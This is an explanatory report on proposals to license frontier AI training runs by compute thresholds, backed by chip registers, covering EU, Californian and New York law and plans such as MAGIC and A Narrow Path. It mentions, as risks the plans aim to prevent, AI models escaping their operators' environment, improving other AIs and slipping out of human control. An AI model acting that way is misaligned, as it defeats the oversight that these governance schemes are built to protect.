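# International licensing of frontier AI training runs, with chip registration as a backstop

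## Training compute, thresholds, licences and chip registers

Under international licensing of frontier AI training runs, no company or government could train an AI model above a certain size without official permission. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those built by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Size means the amount of arithmetic used in training. Some of the plans add a register of the specialised chips that do this arithmetic, so that an authority could find runs for which nobody had sought permission. No treaty of this kind is in force, but researchers and campaign groups have published a fair number of proposals since 2023. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them.

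Proponents of these plans mostly fear that someone will use a very capable model to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or that developers will lose control of such a model. Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how soon it might happen. Proponents think it likely enough to want official approval required before training starts, much as a company needs a permit before it builds a nuclear reactor.

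### Measuring a training run

An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes a large body of text or other data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. People write these large totals as powers of ten. 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much.

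FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures how many operations a chip or data centre can perform each second. FLOP/s is to FLOP as speed is to distance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

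How long a run takes follows from four numbers:

run time = training compute / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C = N × L × H × U, where C is compute, N is the number of chips, L is the duration, H is the peak speed and U is the utilisation.

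A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The H100 is a common unit for counting AI hardware, and holdings of other chips can be converted into "H100-equivalents". Each H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so at that utilisation it delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP over 100 days. Ten times as many chips would finish in ten days if they kept up the same utilisation. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, which would reduce the number needed for a 100-day run to about 23,000.

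Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100 per hour, which they call optimistic. Their estimate implies utilisation above 40%; at 40%, the same hourly price gives roughly $125 million.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the chips. For a common type of language model, the Commission's guidelines give it as roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model processes in training. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Only the developer knows P and D for certain, but a data-centre owner can also see how many chips ran and for how long, so the chip-based method is more useful to an inspector.

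### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists has little evidence to use, since an untrained model can't be tested. Training compute is one of the few things a developer knows in advance, because a large run ties up tens of thousands of expensive chips and no company commits them without working out how long it will need them. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to its preamble, providers allocate compute up front and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will exceed the Act's compute threshold. The Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main run begins.

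Compute use also leaves evidence outside the company. Heim and Koessler argue that a cloud provider could confirm how much compute a customer had used without seeing the model's design or training data, which testing the model's abilities would often expose. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and others, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A large data centre is hard to hide, the few firms that make advanced chips can refuse to sell them, and the chips can be counted. Training methods and data files have none of these properties.

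Compute tracks danger only indirectly. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability on practical tasks, and greater ability can make a model more dangerous if it is misused. Each link is loose, and Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the argument of Sara Hooker, a critic of thresholds, who goes further and holds that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor consistent in direction.

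Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out the few models worth a closer look. Tests of the model itself should then decide what precautions its developer must take. As a rule of thumb, they say, the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties it should trigger. A duty to notify the government easily fits this rule. A licence is a heavier duty, but it can fit if compute decides only who must apply and other evidence decides who gets one. An outright ban above a fixed number of FLOP is much harder to square with their position, because compute alone would then decide the matter. Supporters of a ban can reply that tests of dangerous abilities are still an immature science, as Scholefield and colleagues concede, and that a treaty between rivals needs a line that each side can check from outside the other's laboratories.

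### What counts as training compute

A threshold is only as definite as the count behind it, and there is more than one way to count.

Number format is the smallest difficulty. Chips can use long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and they run faster with short ones; an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format. That keeps the developer's calculation simple, but an inspector who infers FLOP from chips and hours has to know which format the developer used, or the estimate may be off by a factor of two. The Commission also allows a 30% error margin on the reported figure, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used slightly more than 10^25.

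Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates private synthetic data, meaning training material produced by another AI model, must count the compute used to generate it, including for samples it discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used to generate data that anyone can download does not count, because nobody could reliably tell that data apart from other public text.

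When a small model is trained by distillation, meaning that it learns by imitating a larger one, the Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger model. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would include it. In a technical appendix to his essay Keep the Future Human, he proposes counting every computation that could have affected the finished model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and then 5 × 10^24 to train a small one that imitates it. Under the Commission's rules, the small model counts as about half the EU threshold, plus any compute used to generate private data. Under Aguirre's, it counts as 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold. The difference matters little when one company owns both models, because the large one is already subject to the rules, but it matters a good deal when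 someone else owns the large model, perhaps in a country with no such rules.

The two methods nearly agree on failed experiments. Neither counts a trial run that people looked at, learned from and threw away. But Aguirre stops tracing only where a human has made a significant change, so under his wording, experiments that an AI system ran and judged by itself would probably count.

Post-training is the work that developers do on a model after pre-training, the first and largest stage, has given it its general abilities. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also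 noted that many firms might fine-tune the same model, and each would have to measure the compute again. Their advice is less sound now because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. Lawmakers had mostly not followed it anyway, and both the EU and California count post-training compute. But no method of counting solves the problem that a small amount of post-training compute can produce a large gain in ability. By the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have done.

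No existing threshold counts inference, the computation a finished model performs each time someone uses it, and Ansari's September 2026 survey found no regime that attaches a duty to it. A developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers and choosing among them. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses much more computation at inference. These numbers are illustrative, and he reports no measurement behind them, so they indicate the direction of the problem better than its size.

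### Thresholds in existing law

Two numbers dominate the law as it stands in October 2026, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Instrument | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, post-training included | In force; the Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
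| California SB 53 | 10^26, post-training included | Enacted September 2025 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents; more for large companies |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, post-training included | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a report on each new model; more for large companies |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Notify the government of planned runs, report security measures, share results of safety tests |

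None of these makes a developer wait for permission to train. The EU comes closest. A provider that expects to pass 10^25 must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing it, which may well be before training starts. It must report the estimate to two significant figures. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite its size. While the Commission considers the argument, the duties still apply, but the developer can keep training. The Commission can change the threshold as chips and methods improve.

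California's duties apply later in a model's life. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. From 2027 a state department will advise each year on whether the definition of a frontier model still fits. It must consider criteria much like those that favoured using compute: whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

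New York copied California's threshold, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, and reserves its heaviest requirements for companies above the same revenue cutoff. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, these requirements include disclosure statements and fees, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Britain has no statutory threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.

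President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the first of these instruments, lasted from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It set a threshold for training runs and, unlike the later laws in the table, also required companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed in FLOP/s, whether or not anyone was training on them. This reporting requirement was a small step towards a chip register.

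### Reporting, licensing, prohibition and registration

The proposals for an international regime combine four instruments that are easily confused. Under a reporting rule, the developer informs the authority but decides for itself whether to train the model, whereas under a licensing rule the authority decides. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the reporting duties that governments have imposed or considered into notice of a frontier run, information about security, reports of large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. A government could receive all of this information and still have no power to stop a training run.

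Under a training licence, the authority decides whether a run above the threshold may start. In some versions, the run also needs further approval to continue past certain points. The authority can refuse approval or make it conditional on better security or on tests halfway through training.

Under a prohibition, developers cannot apply for a licence to train above the compute threshold. Some plans ban such training entirely, while several allow it only at a joint laboratory, a single international institution with the exclusive right to build the largest models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is forbidden, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals set figures for their thresholds, and the other four concentrate on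 methods of checking and leave the thresholds open. The comparison lists limits in both FLOP/s and FLOP, because some drafters want to restrict how fast a cluster can compute as well as how much computation goes into any single model.

In this report, registration refers to chips, not training runs. A chip register is an official record of who holds AI chips, how many and where. Some writers, including Aguirre, also speak of registering a training run with the authorities, which this report calls reporting. The distinction matters because a developer can hide a run simply by not reporting it, but to hide 29,000 chips it also needs whoever made, sold and installed them to stay silent.

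The case for a chip register as a backstop is that a licence works only if developers apply for it and describe their runs truthfully, and today's regimes have no good means of catching those who do not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the American order and the British arrangement all rely on companies' self-reported figures. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or to discover an undeclared run.

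With a register, an inspector can start from the chips and look for undeclared training runs. A data centre with 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If its operator can account for only 2.5 × 10^26 of that, the remainder is enough for an unlicensed run of 10^26, and the inspector knows which site to visit. This method depends on an accurate utilisation figure. At their theoretical peak the same chips could perform two and a half times as much, so an operator who understated utilisation could hide a large run even if the chip count was correct. Inspectors would therefore need records of chip use as well as ownership.

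A register could also help to prevent runs, if the authority can act on what it finds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in the regulatory scheme. A company that had trained without a licence would then risk its next delivery, a serious loss while advanced chips are scarce. The threat is much weaker against a state that already has all the chips it needs, and a register does not stop a state from acquiring that many. Unless the agreement also sets a stock cap, a ceiling on the chips each state may hold, a government could register every chip honestly, then break the agreement and finish a forbidden run before the others had agreed on a response.

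## The 2023 compute-cap treaty and the multinational AGI consortium

In October and November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain, a handful of authors published plans to stop companies from doing the largest training runs. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, co-wrote three of them: a draft treaty, a proposal for a single world laboratory, and a policy paper that combines the two. The same year Tolga Bilge, who later worked with Miotti, drafted his own treaty, which includes a laboratory. All four plans would cap the compute that companies may use, at levels far below today's legal thresholds. They differ on whether an international body may train above the cap.

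### The treaty and its two thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) presents its plan as a text that governments could sign, with definitions, ratification rules and a role for the United Nations. Wasil also posted its articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and asked readers to help strengthen them.

The treaty sets two compute limits, a Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP and a Moratorium Threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Both refer to the compute needed to develop a system, but the treaty does not specify whether post-training counts. Below 10^21, developers have no duties based on compute. Between the two thresholds, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous abilities and outside audits.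 Above 10^24, each state must prohibit everyone, including its armed forces, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system. Because the ban covers possession and use, companies would have to withdraw any model above that threshold that they were already selling.

These are small runs by current standards. A single H100 at 40% utilisation reaches 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, which costs about $1,250 at $1.80 an hour. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes 290 H100s 100 days and costs about $1.25 million. The treaty would ban training at one hundredth of the compute at which California now asks a developer to publish a report, and a university research group could easily cross the lower threshold.

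Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most of their training in shorter formats. The treaty has no rule for converting them, so a company could argue that a huge run in 16-bit numbers contained almost no FLOPs as the treaty defines them. Negotiators could fix this by adding a one-sentence conversion rule. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems whatever their compute, including those trained under the cap. The treaty contains no test for human-level performance, which is a harder problem, because each state would have to decide for itself whether a model had reached that level.

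The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, because better training methods will steadily reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs. Once a year may be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. It is also unclear who would decide, since the conference is to "discuss possible changes" to the thresholds while a future international agency would adjust them. Until that agency exists, the treaty has no voting rule that could bind a state to a lower threshold it opposed.

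Monitoring depends on each state's promise to report how much advanced hardware it has in "large concentrations", and where, which is a chip register in outline. The reporting procedure must let others verify the declared sites and detect secret ones. But the treaty sets no size for a large concentration, and it defines advanced hardware as any chip that someone could use to build a system above the Danger Threshold. Read literally, that includes a good home computer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of a later draft agreement puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home machine could reach 10^21 FLOP in roughly three to ten months.

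The text leaves the monitoring agency to be created later. States undertake to negotiate in good faith to create it, and to negotiate a protocol for letting independent evaluators work inside their borders. The agency would verify compliance and research very powerful AI with the aim of learning to control it. It could lift the moratorium if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The text does not explicitly permit the agency to exceed the cap in the meantime.

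*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so any two countries could start it, even if neither had an AI industry. A state could leave on six months' notice if it judged that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty sets no schedule of penalties. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, can each veto a response. Even a weaker agreement would benefit from the treaty's provisions for a hotline between leaders, protection for whistleblowers, and regular drills in which a state shows that it can halt a training run at short notice.

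### The reasons for 10^24, and the burden of proof

In *Taking control*, a policy paper for the British summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) justify their choice of 10^24 by putting it at "around the size of ChatGPT" and noting that the great majority of AI development uses far less. They also cite GPT-4's score at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, a 1998 extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that pointed to human-level machines in the 2020s, and forecasts from senior people at Google DeepMind and Anthropic that such machines could arrive within a few years. All this supports stopping somewhere near the models of 2023, if one shares their fears, but it doesn't favour 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. They expect the consortium to set the number and keep changing it. In explaining the trade-off, they warn that a threshold set "too low" would let someone build AGI elsewhere, when they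 must mean too high.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

*Taking control* would require companies working between the two thresholds to prove that their systems are safe before building them. Miotti and Wasil contrast this with the voluntary "responsible scaling policies" of the time, under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds precautions when it finds them. In their view, these policies presume a model safe until somebody shows otherwise, and a company can drop its policy if it distrusts a competitor. Under their plan, a developer might have to show that its model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000.

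They concede that AI experts do not yet know how to demonstrate safety of this kind. If regulators applied the standard strictly, no company could meet it, and the effective ban would begin at the Danger Threshold. If regulators accepted weaker evidence, such as a numerical risk estimate like those used for nuclear reactors, the middle band would work as a licensing scheme. The plan leaves that choice to regulators, and it matters more to companies than the exact position of the upper line.

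*Taking control* also describes a "kill switch". It consists of monitoring to detect an emergency, an alarm to reach the right officials, and a procedure for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from the market. Regulators would practise every few months, for example by working with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the joint laboratory that *Taking control* relies on. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI, and its member states would forbid everyone else to do so.

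The moratorium would cover training runs above a fixed amount of compute, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP. Specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could carry on as before. Members would order cloud providers to refuse any larger run, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That is plausible for a start-up that rents its chips, but this arrangement would do much less to restrain a company or an army that owns its data centres, since the owner would be policing itself. For the longer term, they add a "chip directory" and export controls on AI chips, their designs and the equipment for making them, aimed at states that stay out or break the rules. In 2023 they could assume there were few actors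 to watch. They quote the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute for a state-of-the-art model.

*Membership.* Any state could join. Under the proposal, the United States and China would champion the project with an initial group of supporters, and make an early and credible promise that others may follow. Researchers would be chosen on the basis of expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international balance. Many states would therefore take part in the moratorium, but few in the most sensitive work. This is a sensible way to address the risk of leaks, though most members would have to give up advanced training for good in return for a laboratory they can't enter.

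*Security.* The facility would sit in a neutral place, such as Singapore. Its computers would be disconnected from the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and their work would be compartmentalized. They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and could not join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that governments can keep large secrets. The example is awkward because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

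*Research.* MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and look for equally capable designs that people can understand and keep within known limits. It would move to somewhat more capable designs only after proving such a design safe, and would stop if the proof failed. The authors acknowledge that safer designs may perform worse, a drawback known as a safety tax, and that they have little empirical evidence that such designs will work. They also warn that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could, if it leaked, make the largest models much stronger.

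MAGIC's first products would be scientific, such as cures for disease and extensions of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Since sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, every member could have it. If MAGIC later built general systems that could do much of the world's paid work, members would share the profits equitably. The paper has no formula for dividing those profits, although finance ministries would fight over the shares.

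Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether the plan is politically feasible or what laws would enforce the ban. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could impose national moratoria and then turn them into a treaty. They cite as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But industry had a substitute for those chemicals that it could sell, while MAGIC's researchers have yet to invent the safer designs that would fill that role. The paper also gives no budget or voting rules, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was safe enough to follow with a bigger one.

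### Bilge's treaty

As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit anyone, including the laboratory, from developing models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would study safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The treaty would also set up an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

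Bilge would bar companies from training runs above a compute threshold of 10^23 and leave that work to the laboratory. This limit on companies is ten times tighter than Miotti and Wasil's. Scholefield and colleagues' comparison makes Bilge's plan look more permissive because it lists 10^23 beside Miotti and Wasil's 10^21 as the compute above which each plan would regulate AI. At 10^21, however, a company would only have to show safeguards.

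| Plan | Most a company may use | H100s to reach that in 100 days | Most a joint laboratory may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty | 10^24 FLOP, with safeguards above 10^21 | 290 | No exemption; an agency may lift the ban |
| *Taking control* | 10^24, with proof of safety above a lower threshold | 290 | No fixed limit |
| MAGIC | 10^24 | 290 | No fixed limit |
| Bilge's treaty | 10^23 | 29 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

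Bilge's laboratory could thus work across a 250-fold range of training compute. Reaching its ceiling, which is a quarter of the 10^26 operations at which California's duties start, would take about 7,200 H100s running for 100 days. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposed a similar arrangement in 2024 without numerical thresholds. Under their framework convention, a joint laboratory would take over development above a "tolerable" level of risk, and all development would stop above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed.

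### Whether to exempt a joint laboratory

Critics of an exemption for the consortium argue that if nobody knows how to control a sufficiently capable model, it is equally dangerous whoever trains it. Isolated networks and background checks help prevent theft of the model but do much less to protect people from it. The critics also see no good place to draw the line, because governments will want to make runs just above the cap if those runs are clearly harmless, and the consortium shouldn't make them if they might be disastrous. They add that a rule that binds everyone is easier to defend in public than one with a single exception. Scholefield and colleagues likewise give a research institute no exemption in the treaty they propose.

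Defenders reply that the institution affects the risk even when the model is the same, because a laboratory with a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, can pause to investigate a strange result without falling behind.

The defenders' best argument is the one about racing, but it depends on the cap holding everywhere else. If one large state trained in secret, the consortium would be in a race again, and its members would press it to hurry.

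Security is a weaker argument for the consortium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests that governments could ensure the safety and security of frontier development more efficiently in one international institution than across many developers. A single site is easier to guard than several, but it would also put the most valuable secrets in one place, where staff from rival states would work.

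The promise of shared benefits gives states without frontier companies a reason to sign, but it is a better argument for a joint research institute than for an exemption from the cap. The early benefits that Hausenloy and colleagues describe come from specialised scientific systems, which their moratorium is not meant to restrict. Only the later, larger gains from general systems require training above the cap.

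Defenders can also argue that someone has to learn to control powerful models before any ban can end. Under the compute-cap treaty, the agency needs compelling evidence before it lifts the moratorium, and without an exemption that evidence would have to come from models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Critics can answer that researchers still understand small models poorly and have plenty to learn from them. It is uncertain how far those lessons apply to larger models, because new abilities sometimes surface only after millions of people have used a model, as Hausenloy and colleagues note.

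Much of the disagreement depends on which danger one fears most. An exempt laboratory would reduce the risks of haste, theft and misuse, but it would do little about a model that escapes the control of careful people. Miotti and Wasil worry a great deal about such a loss of control, and they criticize company policies partly because the necessary safeguards do not exist. MAGIC would lack them too, at least at first. *Taking control* responds that MAGIC would build powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely.

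With that condition, the exemption comes close to the treaty's own rule for lifting the ban, which leaves the question of who judges the evidence. In *Taking control*, the consortium sets the thresholds, certifies national regulators, enforces the ban and trains the models. It would be assessing the safety of work it wanted to continue, with unnamed "world leaders" as the only check. An outside body with the power to refuse, or a fixed ceiling like Bilge's, would meet part of the critics' objection. MIRI's later draft exempts activities instead of an institution. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a two-thirds vote of the agency's council can permit larger runs for purposes such as safety tests or medical technology.

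### What became of the drafts

*Taking control* set out a timetable in which one major country would impose a national compute cap, governments would consider the treaty at a second summit six months after the British one, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. No government imposed such a cap, and no treaty had been signed when the year ended in November 2024. Miotti and Wasil had also graded the British summit's possible outcomes beforehand, and rated voluntary measures that left companies to govern themselves "insufficient". The summit produced a plan for safety testing but no limit on training. It failed by that scale, although the testing was new and government institutes have since examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

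The compute cap lasted longer than the treaty's timetable. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a collaborative safety laboratory, access to safe models and a compliance commission. Miotti and Bilge wrote *A Narrow Path* with two other authors in 2024, and ControlAI promotes the plan. MIRI chose the same 10^24 FLOP threshold for its proposed ban on training.

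The idea of a joint laboratory has also been developed separately. PYMNTS describes a later CIGI paper in which Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy work on how to design one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recasts the idea as a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies, which would share the rising cost of large computing clusters and train frontier models on the way to AGI. Governments seem more likely to fund that version. But it leaves out China, so without a wider agreement the laboratory would compete in the race that MAGIC was supposed to end.

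## A Narrow Path and ControlAI's three licences

In October 2024 Miotti and Bilge, with Dave Kasten and James Newport, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. They define superintelligence as AI that outperforms people across a general range of tasks. A year earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* had started with an agreement between states and left national implementation vague. Under *A Narrow Path*, governments would first set up regulators and license large training runs under their own laws, then build international institutions to stop those laws from collapsing under competition. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, has also written a short brief for governments on licensing, with figures specific enough to test.

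### Three phases and a 20-year target

*A Narrow Path* begins with Phase 0, Safety, in which countries would immediately adopt laws that serve four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs or be able to break out of the environment its operators have set for it. No AI may be "unbounded", meaning that its developers can't show what it will not do. And no AI may reach superhuman ability at general tasks. Licensing serves mainly to limit general ability, and it uses compute as a proxy because nobody can yet measure that ability directly.

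Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions so that neither rivalry between states nor a rogue developer undoes the national rules. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could build very powerful systems as tools under their control.

Miotti explained the 20 years in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that with a definite number, drafters have to ask whether all their measures together would hold for that long, not just whether each would help a little. The authors thought superintelligence could arrive in three to fifteen years. Miotti expected governments to be slow, and wanted enough time to build institutions, reach a global agreement and develop the missing science. He admitted that some people find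 20 years too short and others too long. The period is a demanding test for a licensing scheme, because a compute threshold would have to stay effective through two decades of better chips and training methods.

Readers on LessWrong, where the plan was announced, questioned its evidence. One checked the introduction claim by claim. The statement that AI can rival humanity rested on an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, and the estimate that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars had no source. The reader thought AI probably could rival humanity, but a government considering a 20-year prohibition would want better evidence.

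The rule against AIs improving AIs drew a more practical complaint from one reader, who argued that a strict version would be too unpopular to pass and a mild one too weak to help. The plan would let an assistant correct typos or write trivial functions, but not take a major role in AI research. Programmers often let an assistant draft a function and then edit it, and it is hard to say when that help becomes major. *A Narrow Path* replied on the forum by pointing to its definition of "found systems", which limits the rule to AI that a computer finds by mathematical optimisation and leaves out anything that people write themselves. The critic answered that this still covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since training is a form of optimisation. The definition does exempt ordinary software, but it does not help a company that wants to use an AI to build its next model.

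### What the international phase adds

If licensing is only national, a company that can't get a licence in one country can train in another. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that he and his co-authors wanted an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would monitor stockpiles of compute and check that every member enforced the safety conditions and ran its own licensing system. Members would also monitor one another. Each state would thus be obliged to the others to run a licensing system, and the agency could use national records of data centres to help count chips.

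The plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD, which resembles the multinational consortium of 2023. One LessWrong reader called it a Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors, and suggested that industry might accept it more readily if GUARD sold shares and subscriptions. That might win over investors, but paying customers would give the laboratory a commercial reason to hurry, and the case for a monopoly depends on removing such reasons.

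*A Narrow Path* would limit the total computing speed of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. Miotti compared this to breakout time in nuclear arms control, the time a state would need to make a weapon after deciding to break the rules. If a site's speed is capped, inspectors can calculate how long a forbidden run would take there. He said, without giving a figure, that the limit would be fairly high but would still leave a cheat needing more chips and a number of years.

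Whether those two aims fit together depends on the size of the forbidden run. Suppose the agreement bans runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the parties want at least two years' warning. The calculation is:

maximum speed = forbidden compute / (warning time × utilisation)

Two years is about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, so at 40% utilisation the limit comes to 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at peak, or roughly 4,000 H100s. That would be a low limit, since a developer needs about 29,000 H100s to finish the same run in 100 days. If the parties instead allowed 100,000 H100s on one site, a cheat could finish the run in 29 days. For a site of that size to leave two years' warning, the ban would have to start at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

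A limit on each site also does not limit the number of sites. Ten data centres of 4,000 H100s, working together with no loss of efficiency, would cut the two years to 73 days. Miotti answered that training across distant sites is inefficient, because chips must exchange data constantly and the connections between sites are slow. He wanted international monitoring and sanctions to deal with anyone who tried it. He is right that this is inefficient, but a state willing to waste half its compute would still finish in about five months. The limit therefore works only alongside a count of all the chips in a country.

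Miotti accepted that training compute is an imperfect proxy for ability, so the plan's licensing regime has a second trigger. Testers would compare an AI with human remote workers, and if it did better, the law would treat it as if it had crossed the compute threshold. This would catch a small model that a new training method had made unusually capable. But testers can only run the comparison once the model exists, so regulators can't use it to decide which runs to block in advance. The trigger also fits awkwardly with Miotti's assurance, in the same interview, that society could automate most labour without superintelligence. An AI that could do most remote jobs better than people would presumably need a licence, and might come close to the general ability that the plan forbids.

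He thought states could begin by sending inspectors to large data centres. Later, chips might themselves check that a run had a valid licence.

### The three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 into independent national regulators. The brief has a general version and a British version. The British one probably dates from 2025, judging by the minister and the institute it names. Both contain the same three licences with the same numbers.

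| Licence | Who needs it | When | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | AI developers | Training above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | Operating above 10^17 FLOP/s | Hardware tracking and customer identity checks |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Before developing the application | Changes to the model must stay within the safety rules; approval is automatic if they add no significant ability |

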